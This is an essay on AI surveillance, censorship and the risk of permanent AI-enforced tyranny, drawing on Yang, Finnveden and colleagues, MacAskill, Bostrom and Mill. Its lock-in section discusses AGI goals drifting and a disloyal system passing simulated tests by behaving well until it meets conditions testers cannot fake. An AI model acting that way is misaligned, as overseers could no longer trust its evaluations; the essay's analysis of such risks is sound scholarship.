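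This argument's weakness is that people who believe the bluff don't post, so they never learn it is a bluff. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But defying a police force that makes mistakes is much riskier than ignoring a bad forecast.

Some evidence from China suggests that fear of surveillance fades. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they watch one another, but that the effect weakens as people get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk. The Wikipedia readers who returned after the Snowden disclosures may have adjusted in a similar way. But a government can revive the fear by publicising a few arrests, and as detection improves, the real risk of being caught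 comes closer to what the government threatens.

### What frightened people don't post

Fear can also spoil the data that AI learns from. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an authoritarian ruler who wants to silence dissent so that people can't organise, but also wants to know what they really think so that their anger doesn't surprise him. The more effectively he silences people, the harder it becomes to find out what they think.

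Farrell discusses work by Eddie Yang, another political scientist, on whether AI removes this trade-off. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to judge how politically sensitive a post is. He then simulated how well a censor's AI could learn from such data. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved the AI's accuracy, but it improved significantly when he added posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where the Chinese government didn't censor them.

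In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, particularly during political crises, when a government most needs it to work. In a crisis, people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves for years, so the software has seen few examples of them. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

The Twitter result also shows that a censor can partly get around this problem by collecting posts from abroad, as long as there are free countries where people write them. Modern language models are trained on huge amounts of uncensored text, so they can recognise a complaint about the Communist Party even if their training data included none from Weibo. This probably makes the problem less serious than it was for the software Yang tested. But foreign text won't contain puns that people in China have only just invented,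 and people abroad may be angry about different things.

Private messages are likely to be more candid than public posts, though many WeChat users know that their messages aren't really private. Records of what people do are harder to falsify than opinions. A dissident can praise the mayor in every message, but if he takes the train to a political meeting, his phone company can track the journey unless he leaves his phone at home. Fear therefore probably reduces AI's accuracy least when it tracks people's movements and most when it tries to measure the government's popularity.

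Yang's experiment tested how well AI censors posts, not how long regimes last. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, mostly without reliable measures of public opinion, so a regime can survive with bad data. But bad data may still allow a policy to continue long after most people have turned against it.

### Blank paper and the end of zero-covid

For nearly three years, local officials in China enforced strict lockdowns under a policy known as zero-covid. Their superiors judged them on keeping order, so they had good reason to be too strict. In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, people protested in cities across the country, and many held up blank sheets of paper. Everybody in the crowd knew what the sheets meant, even though they contained no forbidden words for a filter to find.

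Surveillance may have helped to cause these White Paper protests. Health codes had confined huge numbers of people at one time or another, so they could all be angry about the same thing without ever having discussed it. A warning to one critic gives only that critic a grievance. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues more generally that tools of control can create the discontent they are supposed to suppress. But many people would have hated the lockdowns even if officials had enforced them with paper passes.

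On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as the sudden loosening that follows when a government has set its cut-offs too low for too long. The protests were not the only reason for the change. The policy was also straining the economy and the local officials who had to enforce it, and senior officials said the latest variant was weaker. But the episode shows that people could still protest in large numbers, and the government could still reverse a major policy, even in the country with the most extensive surveillance.

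The authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests. In Leipzig in 1989, the size of the crowd protected the marchers on the night. Cameras and phone records now let the police track down protesters one at a time over the following months. If people come to expect this, they will feel less protected by a big crowd, and those who would once have joined a protest of 5,000 may wait until it reaches 50,000. AI could then become more effective at preventing protests than it has been so far.

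### Iran's cameras and the January 2026 uprising

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the Iranian government installed AI street cameras to detect women who weren't wearing the compulsory hijab. Many women continued to defy the rule. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias.

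Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". This is an unconfirmed estimate, but even a tenth as many deaths would have been a massacre.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), an MIT economist suggested that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because better technology lets them stop unrest before it starts. Iran clearly didn't fit this pattern, since it had AI cameras on its streets and still faced a revolt. But the cameras are a poor test of the idea because they were used to detect uncovered hair, and a system designed to find people organising an uprising might not have failed.

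China and Iran probably responded differently mainly because of what was at stake. Some Chinese protesters made political demands, but the most widely shared complaint was the lockdowns, which the Communist Party could end and stay in power. Iran's rulers faced a mass uprising and had no similar concession likely to satisfy the crowds. AI doesn't seem to have decided the outcome in either country.

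Both cases also involve protests that surveillance had already failed to prevent. Protests that it does prevent never make the news, so a list of famous uprisings makes surveillance look less effective than it is. *AI-tocracy* partly avoids this bias because it covers quiet months as well as violent ones, which is a good reason to give it more weight than either case. But China had no nationwide uprising between 2014 and 2020, so the study can't show whether AI that reduces ordinary unrest would also work when millions of people are angry at once.

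When surveillance failed in Iran, the government's survival depended on armed men willing to fire into crowds. In Leipzig, the security forces let the march go ahead. An autocrat with a very good surveillance system still needs to know whether his own forces would shoot protesters or let them march, unless he has machines that will shoot on command.

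## How a controlling order could become permanent

A ruler whose machines will shoot on command will still die, and his heirs may want something different. The machines may also change as they learn, or a foreign army may destroy them. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve all these problems. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

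Their argument has three premises:

1. People could store detailed values for a very long time without losing any information.
2. Institutions run by AGI could go on pursuing those values competently and faithfully.
3. An institution with far more military and economic power than everybody else could stop anyone from disrupting it.

If all three are true, a government could last for millions of years. Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this is feasible but say much less about how likely anyone is to create such a government.

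### Storing values without loss

Suppose a ruler wants to ban rival political parties forever. He can write the ban into a constitution, but after he dies, judges will have to decide whether, say, an online club with ten million members counts as a party, and they may be more lenient than he would have been. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can determine what the Bible's authors would have thought about modern technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the ruler and then answer for him after his death. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, he could leave a copy of himself to decide these cases.

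A stored mind is data, and hardware faults can corrupt data. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each errs 1% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Extra copies reduce the risk very quickly.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
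|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | About 1 in 3 million |

If the institution checks the copies once a year and replaces any faulty ones, three copies still have about a one in four chance of failing within a thousand years. Fifteen copies have less than a one in a million chance of failing within a million years.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If there is also a 0.1% chance that something damages every copy at once, no number of copies will bring the risk below 0.1%. A meteor could destroy every copy stored on one computer, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping copies all over the world and eventually in space. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. But distance wouldn't protect against a flaw in the software, because every copy would have it.

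### Why an intact goal can still change

Error correction ensures that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but not that an AGI will want the same things after a century of learning. A woman with a perfect memory may still change her politics after reading a convincing book. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI's goals might shift similarly, especially if those goals, like a human's, aren't cleanly separate from its knowledge and habits. The concepts in a goal can also change their meaning. An AGI ordered to ban political parties might learn so much about how people organise that it no longer thinks "party" is a useful category.

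One remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original AGI for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But if the world has changed a lot, the fresh copy's goals may shift as it learns about those changes. The institution could therefore start several copies, give each a different summary of the case, and see whether they agree.

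Voting removes random drift but not drift that affects every copy. If a good argument against the ban persuades all of them, they will vote unanimously to lift it. To guard against this, the institution could have copies that haven't heard the argument supervise those that have. It could also test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. A disloyal system could still pass the simulations by behaving well until it encountered something that testers can't fake, such as decades of real experience.

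The most drastic remedy is to avoid dangerous ideas altogether. An institution could refuse to consider certain arguments, or stop philosophical and even technological progress throughout society. A ban that makes no sense could then survive because nobody examined it.

All of this assumes that developers can give an AGI the intended goal. How to do so is known as the alignment problem, and it remains unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues think a would-be permanent ruler faces an easier version of it. He needs only human-level AI, and its values need only be close to his own. He can also use slow and expensive methods, because he can forbid everyone else from using better AI. But he can impose such a ban only once he is dominant. Until then, he is competing with other developers and may have to rely on systems he doesn't fully understand.

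Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storage and preventing disruption solid, but they are somewhat less certain that AGI would keep its goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last a few million years on Earth, because an institution could give up growth and new technology and stagnate. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if aliens don't interfere, and they consider the case for giving this at least a 20% chance fairly robust.

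### Keeping everyone else from interfering

The third premise starts from an institution that is already dominant. Such an institution could build enough loyal AGIs to outnumber everyone who might oppose it, and could in principle assign one to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching 8 billion people all the time would cost:

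$10 × 24 hours × 365 days × 8 billion people ≈ $700 trillion a year

This cost is about six times the world's annual output. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion, or about 6% of world output. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so a hundredfold fall would take 8 to 26 years if that trend continued. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely. It might only need to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

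Natural disasters would rarely threaten a controlling order. Ord has estimated that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, which is about once in a million years. Machines with nuclear power could also survive many disasters that humans couldn't. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the order could withstand hacking, since one attack might do worldwide damage if a single institution ran everything.

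The biggest gap in the argument is how an institution would become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues claim that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set it up. MacAskill suggests ways that lock-in could happen without a single dominant institution. Two rival countries could sign a treaty and have AGIs in both countries enforce it indefinitely. Or, if new weapons made territory much easier to defend than to attack, several locked-in governments could exist side by side.

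### What each premise would have changed

In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or just happened not to last. Each of the three premises would remove a reason why such regimes have ended or softened.

| Premise | What it would remove | Past example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values can be stored without loss | New leaders who change course | Khrushchev after Stalin | A flaw shared by every copy |
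| AGI keeps pursuing them | Soldiers and officials who stop obeying | Leipzig in October 1989 | Goals that shift as the AGI learns |
| A dominant institution can prevent disruption | Foreign armies, and the example of richer countries | The defeat of Nazi Germany | Nobody becomes dominant, or hackers attack worldwide |

To become permanent, a regime would need a leader who doesn't die, forces that stay loyal, and no outside rival strong enough to defeat it. Even if Hitler had been immortal and his soldiers perfectly loyal, he would still have lost the war, because the Allies had far more tanks, planes and men.

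New technology has also changed people's values without directly overthrowing anyone. Farming favoured societies that accepted hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such changes to stop once people have invented every major technology. These changes may matter less even before then, because a new invention is unlikely to help a weak group overtake a power that is already far ahead.

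### Whether a rare event must happen eventually

Permanent tyranny could be unlikely in any one century and still become likely over many. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in "most important century"* that a society that hasn't locked itself in keeps getting new chances to do so, while a few years under rulers who want lock-in might be enough to bring it about for good. If the chance of falling into a tyranny that never ends is 1% per century, the chance of having fallen into it after n centuries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% after 69 centuries and reaches 95% after about 300.

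The result changes completely if there is a way out. Suppose a tyranny has a 9% chance of ending each century. In the long run, the share of time spent under tyranny is:

1% ÷ (1% + 9%) = 10%

The society would still fall into tyranny repeatedly, and each tyranny would last 11 centuries on average. That is long enough to count as stable totalitarianism, but the society would be free of it for 90% of history. If the chance of escape were only 0.01% per century, the society would be under tyranny 99% of the time.

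The chance of entering a permanent tyranny might fall over time. If it were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total chance of ever entering one would be only about 2%. Democracy can also become permanent. If a society had a 3% chance per century of settling permanently into democracy and a 1% chance of settling permanently into tyranny, it would have a 75% chance of ending up democratic.

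Finnveden and colleagues use a similar argument but conclude only that some features of society will probably stabilise eventually. If the chance of tyranny fell to almost nothing and stayed there, something would have to be keeping it low, such as institutions that reliably stopped would-be dictators, and that safeguard would itself be a stable feature of society. The argument is convincing in this modest form, but it gives no reason to think that whatever lasts will be oppressive. Nobody knows the real rates, because no society has yet locked itself in.

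### Gaining time to gain more time

A new dictatorship could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves secure for another 20 years, and then use those 20 years to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a controlling order becomes permanent depends on how fast its leaders' risk of losing power falls. If the risk stayed at 10% in each stage, they would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and would certainly fall eventually. If it started at 10% and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never falling. There is little historical evidence for risk falling this way, since even North Korea's Kims still have to worry about succession and war. MacAskill would reply that no past ruler had AGI to help with those problems.

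Because power can build up like this, the decisive moment may come long before anything looks permanent. MacAskill therefore prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence, meaning an effect that:

- might easily not have happened
- lasts for a large part of civilisation's future
- predictably makes that future better or worse

MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests that nobody can get out. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who studies lock-in, agrees that "persistent path dependence" may be more precise, but keeps "lock-in" because it is easier to remember and gets the point across. MacAskill thinks the US Founding Fathers might turn out to be an example of this persistence. If the United States led the world in AGI and built the new order on its constitution, some of the founders' values could last for an extremely long time.

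The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Cities, companies and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but it "rots", usually because the systems around it change until it no longer works properly. He also doubts that one power could use AI to get so far ahead that it took over the world.

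Hanson wrote this before *AGI and Lock-in* came out, and the paper's remedies partly answer his first objection. Unlike a city, an AGI institution could regularly restart its founders to check whether it still agrees with them. It could also stop the world around it from changing, so that its software didn't rot. But a country that stagnates while its rivals progress will fall behind, as Caplan expects of hermit kingdoms. Stagnation is therefore safe only for an institution with no serious rivals, so the second premise depends partly on the third.

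The most important disagreement is about competition between societies. Karnofsky thinks that technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what its people are doing, but that it is less likely to remove the threat of attack from outside. But he gives three ways that threat could disappear: the first developer of very advanced AI might get centuries ahead of everyone else in technology, the great powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements in space might be easy to defend. He says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in. Hanson adds that a central power strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in could itself produce one.

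### How much the probability estimates are worth

In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He admitted that this involved "complexity and guesswork". He also gave figures for particular circumstances, which 80,000 Hours reproduces.

| Circumstance | Caplan's probability |
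|---|---|
| None specified | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with people free to reproduce as they wish | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so his overall estimate depends mostly on how likely the world is to unite under one government. If those two outcomes were the only possibilities, his overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. Someone who put that chance at 2% would get an overall estimate of about 0.6% from the same figures.

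Stephen Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century. The first is a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, the second a 25% chance that somebody tries to use it for this, and the third a 5% chance that they succeed:

25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%

The last figure is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist. He is very unsure of all three guesses, and small disagreements about them compound. Doubling each guess raises the result to 2.5%, and halving each lowers it to about 0.04%.

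Caplan's estimate is about 16 times Clare's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Caplan's period is ten times longer, and he counts only a world government that lasts at least a thousand years. Clare sets no minimum duration and also discusses a regime that controls a single large country. Repeating Clare's 0.3% for ten centuries would give about 3%, close to Caplan's 5%, but the similarity would mean very little. If AI makes permanent rule possible this century, the 25% chance of that won't apply again in the next. Caplan's figures also date from 2008 and consider genetic screening but not AI.

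MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. A lasting democracy could reduce the variance just as a lasting dictatorship could, so this headline figure is not a probability of tyranny.

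There are no past cases to base these numbers on, so they are useful mainly for showing what each forecaster thinks matters most. For Caplan it is the number of independent countries, and for Clare it is how hard other people would fight back. It seems reasonable to treat the risk as more than negligible, but not to base any decision on whether it is 0.3% or 5%.

### Whether secure rulers would still demand conformity

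Rulers have usually punished critics because critics might one day overthrow them. A ruler with perfectly loyal machines would not have this fear, so repression would lose its strategic purpose. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would have little or no reason to control what its people said. They make two partial exceptions. The institution might have to suppress arguments that could change its AGIs' goals, or technologies that could threaten it, such as AI better than its own.

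Rulers may be able to keep control without surveillance by choosing what their subjects want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with beings who sincerely supported him. There would be no dissent, and no preference falsification because nobody would have views to hide. The dictatorship might look free to a visitor, but nobody in it would ever want to change it.

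Greed would also matter less. Leopold II's agents terrorised people in the Congo to get rubber, but a ruler with machines to do the work would gain nothing from doing so. He could make everyone rich while giving up little himself. Some rulers would probably become more generous if they no longer feared for their lives.

But strategy and greed explain only part of what past rulers did. By the late 1930s Stalin had defeated all his serious rivals, and he still had around a million people murdered in the Great Terror. He may not have believed he was safe. A future ruler could have the same fear, because even an excellent AI adviser can't prove that no threat will ever appear, and a frightened ruler may not trust its reassurances.

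Ideology is another reason to continue, since totalitarian rulers also wanted people to believe in them. A ruler who considers disbelief a sin won't tolerate it just because the unbelievers are harmless. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade to wipe out the heresy of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, according to MacAskill.

Some rulers may also enjoy cruelty. MacAskill thinks people who fight their way to the top of a global dictatorship are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Hadshar warns in her profile for 80,000 Hours that unchecked power can lead to atrocities. Even a mildly spiteful ruler would be dangerous, since repression would take so few resources that he might keep monitoring everyone just because he dislikes insults.

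The machines could also continue a policy after its purpose had gone. Suppose a ruler who feared a revolt banned criticism and told an AGI to enforce the ban forever. A human police chief might quietly stop enforcing it once the danger had passed. Depending on how carefully the ruler had worded the order, an AGI might follow it literally and keep arresting people, or follow his reasons for giving it and stop.

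Even if a secure ruler lifted the penalties, people might stay quiet. In 1957 many Chinese intellectuals accepted the Communist Party's invitation to criticise it, and then lost their jobs or their freedom for it. Anyone who remembered this would be slow to believe a similar offer. Distrust outlasted the Stasi in East Germany, and habits of silence could likewise pass from parents to children. The habits would probably weaken over several generations if nobody reinforced them.

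Freer speech wouldn't necessarily make the order less permanent. A ruler who didn't depend on anyone could let people publish whatever they liked about him and ignore it. Critics would no longer risk their jobs, but they couldn't make him correct a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. Its AGIs would then have to accept a vote that went against the people who built them.

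## The case for central control and the value of pluralism

Some philosophers think the world may one day need far more surveillance and central authority than it has now, even though a tyrant could misuse both.

### If anyone could build a bomb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or collected all the glass, and people with a grudge or a delusion would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He thinks some future invention, perhaps in biology, might be as easy to use for mass destruction as the imagined bomb.

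Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99% of them, more than 80 would still succeed. The police would therefore have to catch almost every plotter before the attack, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.

Bostrom describes a system that might manage this. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings in real time, and an officer would review anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

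But here too, plotters are so rare that even accurate software would flag mostly innocent people. Software that was 99% accurate would wrongly flag about 80 million people, or 10,000 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the software could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

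Preventive policing wouldn't help much if governments were the danger. A new weapon might let whichever country struck first win a war almost unharmed, and countries might then attack for fear of being attacked first. Or billions of people might each do a little damage that added up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom thinks these cases call for global governance, meaning institutions that can reliably make countries cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. Some dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk.

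### How much the hypothesis supports

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present limited policing, weak global governance and widely varying human motives. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

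He concludes only that the hypothesis gives a reason for more control, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his plan a one-size-fits-all antidote, but, as a commenter there rightly objects, he also discusses the dangers. He warns that an intolerant majority could use such surveillance to impose its views on every part of life, and that people who think everything is on the record may become "blandly conventional". If a bad ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

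Bostrom argues that governments may not be able to wait for a dangerous invention to appear before building the surveillance system, because it would take years to build and the world might have only days or hours to respond. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took power next. As one remedy, he suggests requiring several independent groups to approve its use.

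Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad each outcome would be. The world could recover from devastation in Bostrom's sense, but not from a permanent tyranny. To someone who considers permanent tyranny ten times as bad, a system that cut the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points would be worth having only if it added less than 1 point to the chance of permanent tyranny. Nobody can estimate either change in probability well enough to settle the matter.

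In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to do so. This would protect only against dangers somebody had foreseen, but it would not require watching most people.

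The hypothesis also gives no reason to punish critics. Bostrom has in mind policing acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, such as blowing up a city. But microphones used to detect bomb plots can also pick up criticism of the president.

### One authority instead of many rivals

Hadshar, in a profile for 80,000 Hours, considers some further benefits of concentrated power. A sole AI developer would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no rivals to beat. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. Fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons if only one organisation had the most dangerous systems.

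The Cold War makes the point about war quite persuasive. The United States and the Soviet Union knew they might destroy each other by accident, yet at the peak they had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, and decades of talks achieved only limited disarmament. An authority above them could have ordered them to disarm.

But the world would get these benefits only after one side had won. Hadshar warns that the prospect of a single winner could make the race more dangerous, because every other side would lose everything. A country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack first. Stronger control within each country wouldn't solve this. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

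Hadshar thinks some mix of regulation, international agreements and technical research could control these risks without a single ruler. She isn't sure whether concentrated power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI overall. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan particularly fears that governments frightened of catastrophe will adopt measures, such as widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian movement could later take over.

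### Rights that nobody can repeal

Even people who distrust central control may want some things to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that some stability may be needed to permanently prevent bad forms of lock-in. For example, a society that could always vote to abolish elections might eventually do so, and then be unable to vote to restore them.

Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The drafters had just seen the Nazis destroy both. But the US Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In the British magazine Prospect, a reviewer of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* worries about this kind of mistake, and would rather protect broad principles that help a society improve its morals than any particular moral position.

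Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Elections and free speech might then be permanent, while tax rates and marriage laws could still change. This seems much safer than making particular policies permanent, since free speech and elections help people correct their other mistakes. But somebody would still have to decide which kinds of change to allow, and a mistake in that decision would be the hardest to undo.

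### Mill on error and experiments in living

Mill thought that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong. The silenced opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear it forget why they believe the opposite.

Suppose a wise ruler has a 90% chance of being right on each of 20 separate questions. His chance of being right on all of them is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. He is probably wrong about a couple and doesn't know which, so he needs critics.

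This argument requires diversity of opinion. Mill also wanted diversity in how people live, so that others could see how these "experiments in living" turn out. Neither kind of diversity strictly requires divided power, because a tolerant monarch could allow both.

A good objection is that open debate doesn't reliably favour the truth. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Mill didn't think that truth always wins, and he acknowledged that persecution has often suppressed it. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that a society with critics is more likely to notice its mistakes than one without them. He also wouldn't have defended every experiment in living, because he let society restrain people who harm others, which would include someone growing smallpox at home.

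### Popper on removing bad rulers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people should start by asking how a country can stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule. He thought that asking who should rule encourages people to look for the best rulers and then trust them with unlimited power. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed.

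Popper's argument depends mainly on divided power. Someone other than the ruler must count the votes, and soldiers must accept the result. The argument requires little variety in how people live, since a village where everyone has the same religion and the same job can still vote out a mayor who steals.

Voters usually remove a government only after it has done the damage, which would be too late if its mistake had let someone release a deadly virus. That is a reason to act early against dangerous people, but not a reason to make the rulers who do so impossible to remove. For example, airports search passengers before they board, and voters can still dismiss the government responsible for airport security.

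### Berlin on values that conflict

Mill's argument has the most force when rulers make mistakes, but Isaiah Berlin's applies even if they know all the facts. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin argued that the things people rightly value, such as freedom, equality and security, can conflict, and that no formula gives the correct balance between them. A nun and a mother of six may both live well, but neither can have everything that is good in the other's life. A ruler who made everyone live in one of these ways would destroy something valuable, even if the chosen way of life was a good one.

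This argument supports having different ways of life more than it supports dividing power, since an autocrat can leave people's customs alone. The Ottoman sultans, for example, let Christians and Jews run many of their own schools and marriage courts, though they gave both groups a lower legal status than Muslims.

Berlin's critics reply that if no ranking of values is correct, a government can put order ahead of freedom as reasonably as the reverse. Berlin thought that people who face such choices need the freedom to make them. This is a good answer for a personal choice like the nun's, but a weaker one for a choice that affects everyone, such as how much privacy to give up for safety from terrorists.

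Peace and variety may also conflict. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) argues that the absence of an empire helps different values to flourish, but notes that Renaissance Italy, one example, also had relentless war. However, free speech and the division of labour may also produce variety, so a peaceful world need not be uniform.

### MacAskill on moral exploration

MacAskill applies a version of Mill's argument to the very long run. He wants a "morally exploratory" world in which people keep testing and improving their moral views before anything becomes permanent. Hadshar imagines the Romans or the Victorians having made their moral blind spots permanent policy. Few people today would want to live under either set of policies, and our descendants may feel the same about ours.

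In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill complains that almost nobody has described a good society for the time after AI far surpasses humans. He suggests aiming for an intermediate society from which people could still reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he argues that preventing autocracy is a key way to keep options open.

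Moral exploration needs different opinions to compare, different ways of life to learn from, and enough division of power that no group can end it early. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* connects moral exploration with free speech, religious tolerance and the rule of law, and points out that recent moral progress came only after such institutions spread. That timing is consistent with the institutions having caused the progress, but doesn't prove it.

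One objection is that openness is itself a controversial value. The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* grants that future generations may regret inheriting an open society, but still considers openness the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. Exploring different values could also lead an open society back to slavery, so MacAskill has to assume that continued thought and argument will improve people's values more often than worsen them.

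Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. Someone who refuses to fight in a war may have nothing new to teach future generations, and her reasons may be bad. Many people would still think it wrong to force her to fight, and the value of moral exploration doesn't explain why.

### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

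Imagine a council that governs the whole world well. It has excellent AI advisers, makes everyone rich and punishes nobody. People can publish any criticism they like, and the council reads it, but no election, court or strike can overrule the council. When a woman objects to a dam that will flood her valley, the council sends her a long, courteous reply, offers her a better house elsewhere and builds the dam.

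| Argument | Is it a reason to reject the council? |
|---|---|
| Mill on error | Only partly, since critics can speak but can't make the council act |
| Mill on experiments in living | No, if the council leaves people to live as they like |
| Popper on removing rulers | Yes, unless the council is certain to stay good |
| Berlin on conflicting values | Only where the council imposes one way of life |
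| MacAskill on moral exploration | Yes, if the council would never change its own values |

Popper's argument is the most important of these in practice. If the council has a 1% chance each decade of turning cruel or incompetent, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years, and nobody could then remove it. Nobody could know that a real council would always be good. Hadshar points out that even well-meaning rulers would face no consequences if they stopped caring. She allows that somebody decent might take power reluctantly to stop a reckless AI race, but doesn't find this very likely.

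Berlin's argument is of limited use to the woman in the valley. The council's advisers can calculate how much electricity the dam will produce, but they can't prove that electricity matters more than her home. But an elected government would face the same conflict and might also build the dam.

Two other objections apply even to a council that never makes a mistake. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a good and all-seeing despot and feared that people who grew up under him would become passive, because they would have no say in their own fate. This worry has some merit, but a single vote in a large democracy rarely decides anything either, and people can find plenty of challenge in their work or families.

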